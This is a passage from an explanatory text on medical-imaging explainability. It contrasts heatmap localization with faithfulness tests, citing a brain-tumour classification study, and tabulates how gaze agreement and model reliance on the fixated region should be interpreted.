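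A region test and a comparison with gaze measure different things, so the first doesn't replace the second. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify brain tumours and to produce consistent heatmaps when the image was flipped or cropped. The share of heatmaps with their highest point inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. But across three tests that removed or restored the highlighted parts, scores improved on one, got worse on another and stayed the same on the third.

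The table combines the two measurements. Reliance is high if altering the fixated region changes the output clearly more than altering matched random regions does.

| | High reliance on the fixated region | Low reliance on the fixated region |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement with gaze** | The model uses the region the expert looked at, but possibly the wrong feature in it. Change individual features within the region, and test other suspected shortcuts and another hospital's images. | The map gives false reassurance, as in the chest-drain example, or other regions contain redundant evidence. Do not present the map as an explanation. Alter suspected shortcuts, then several regions together. |
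| **Low agreement with gaze** | The map probably misses evidence that the model uses. Do not reject the model because of the map. Try another mapping method, and check whether the model also relies on places the expert did not fixate. | The model may be using a shortcut, a global cue or valid evidence that the expert did not fixate. Alter unfixated regions and the whole image, and check whether the correct answer changes too. Do not rely on the model until these tests identify what it uses. |
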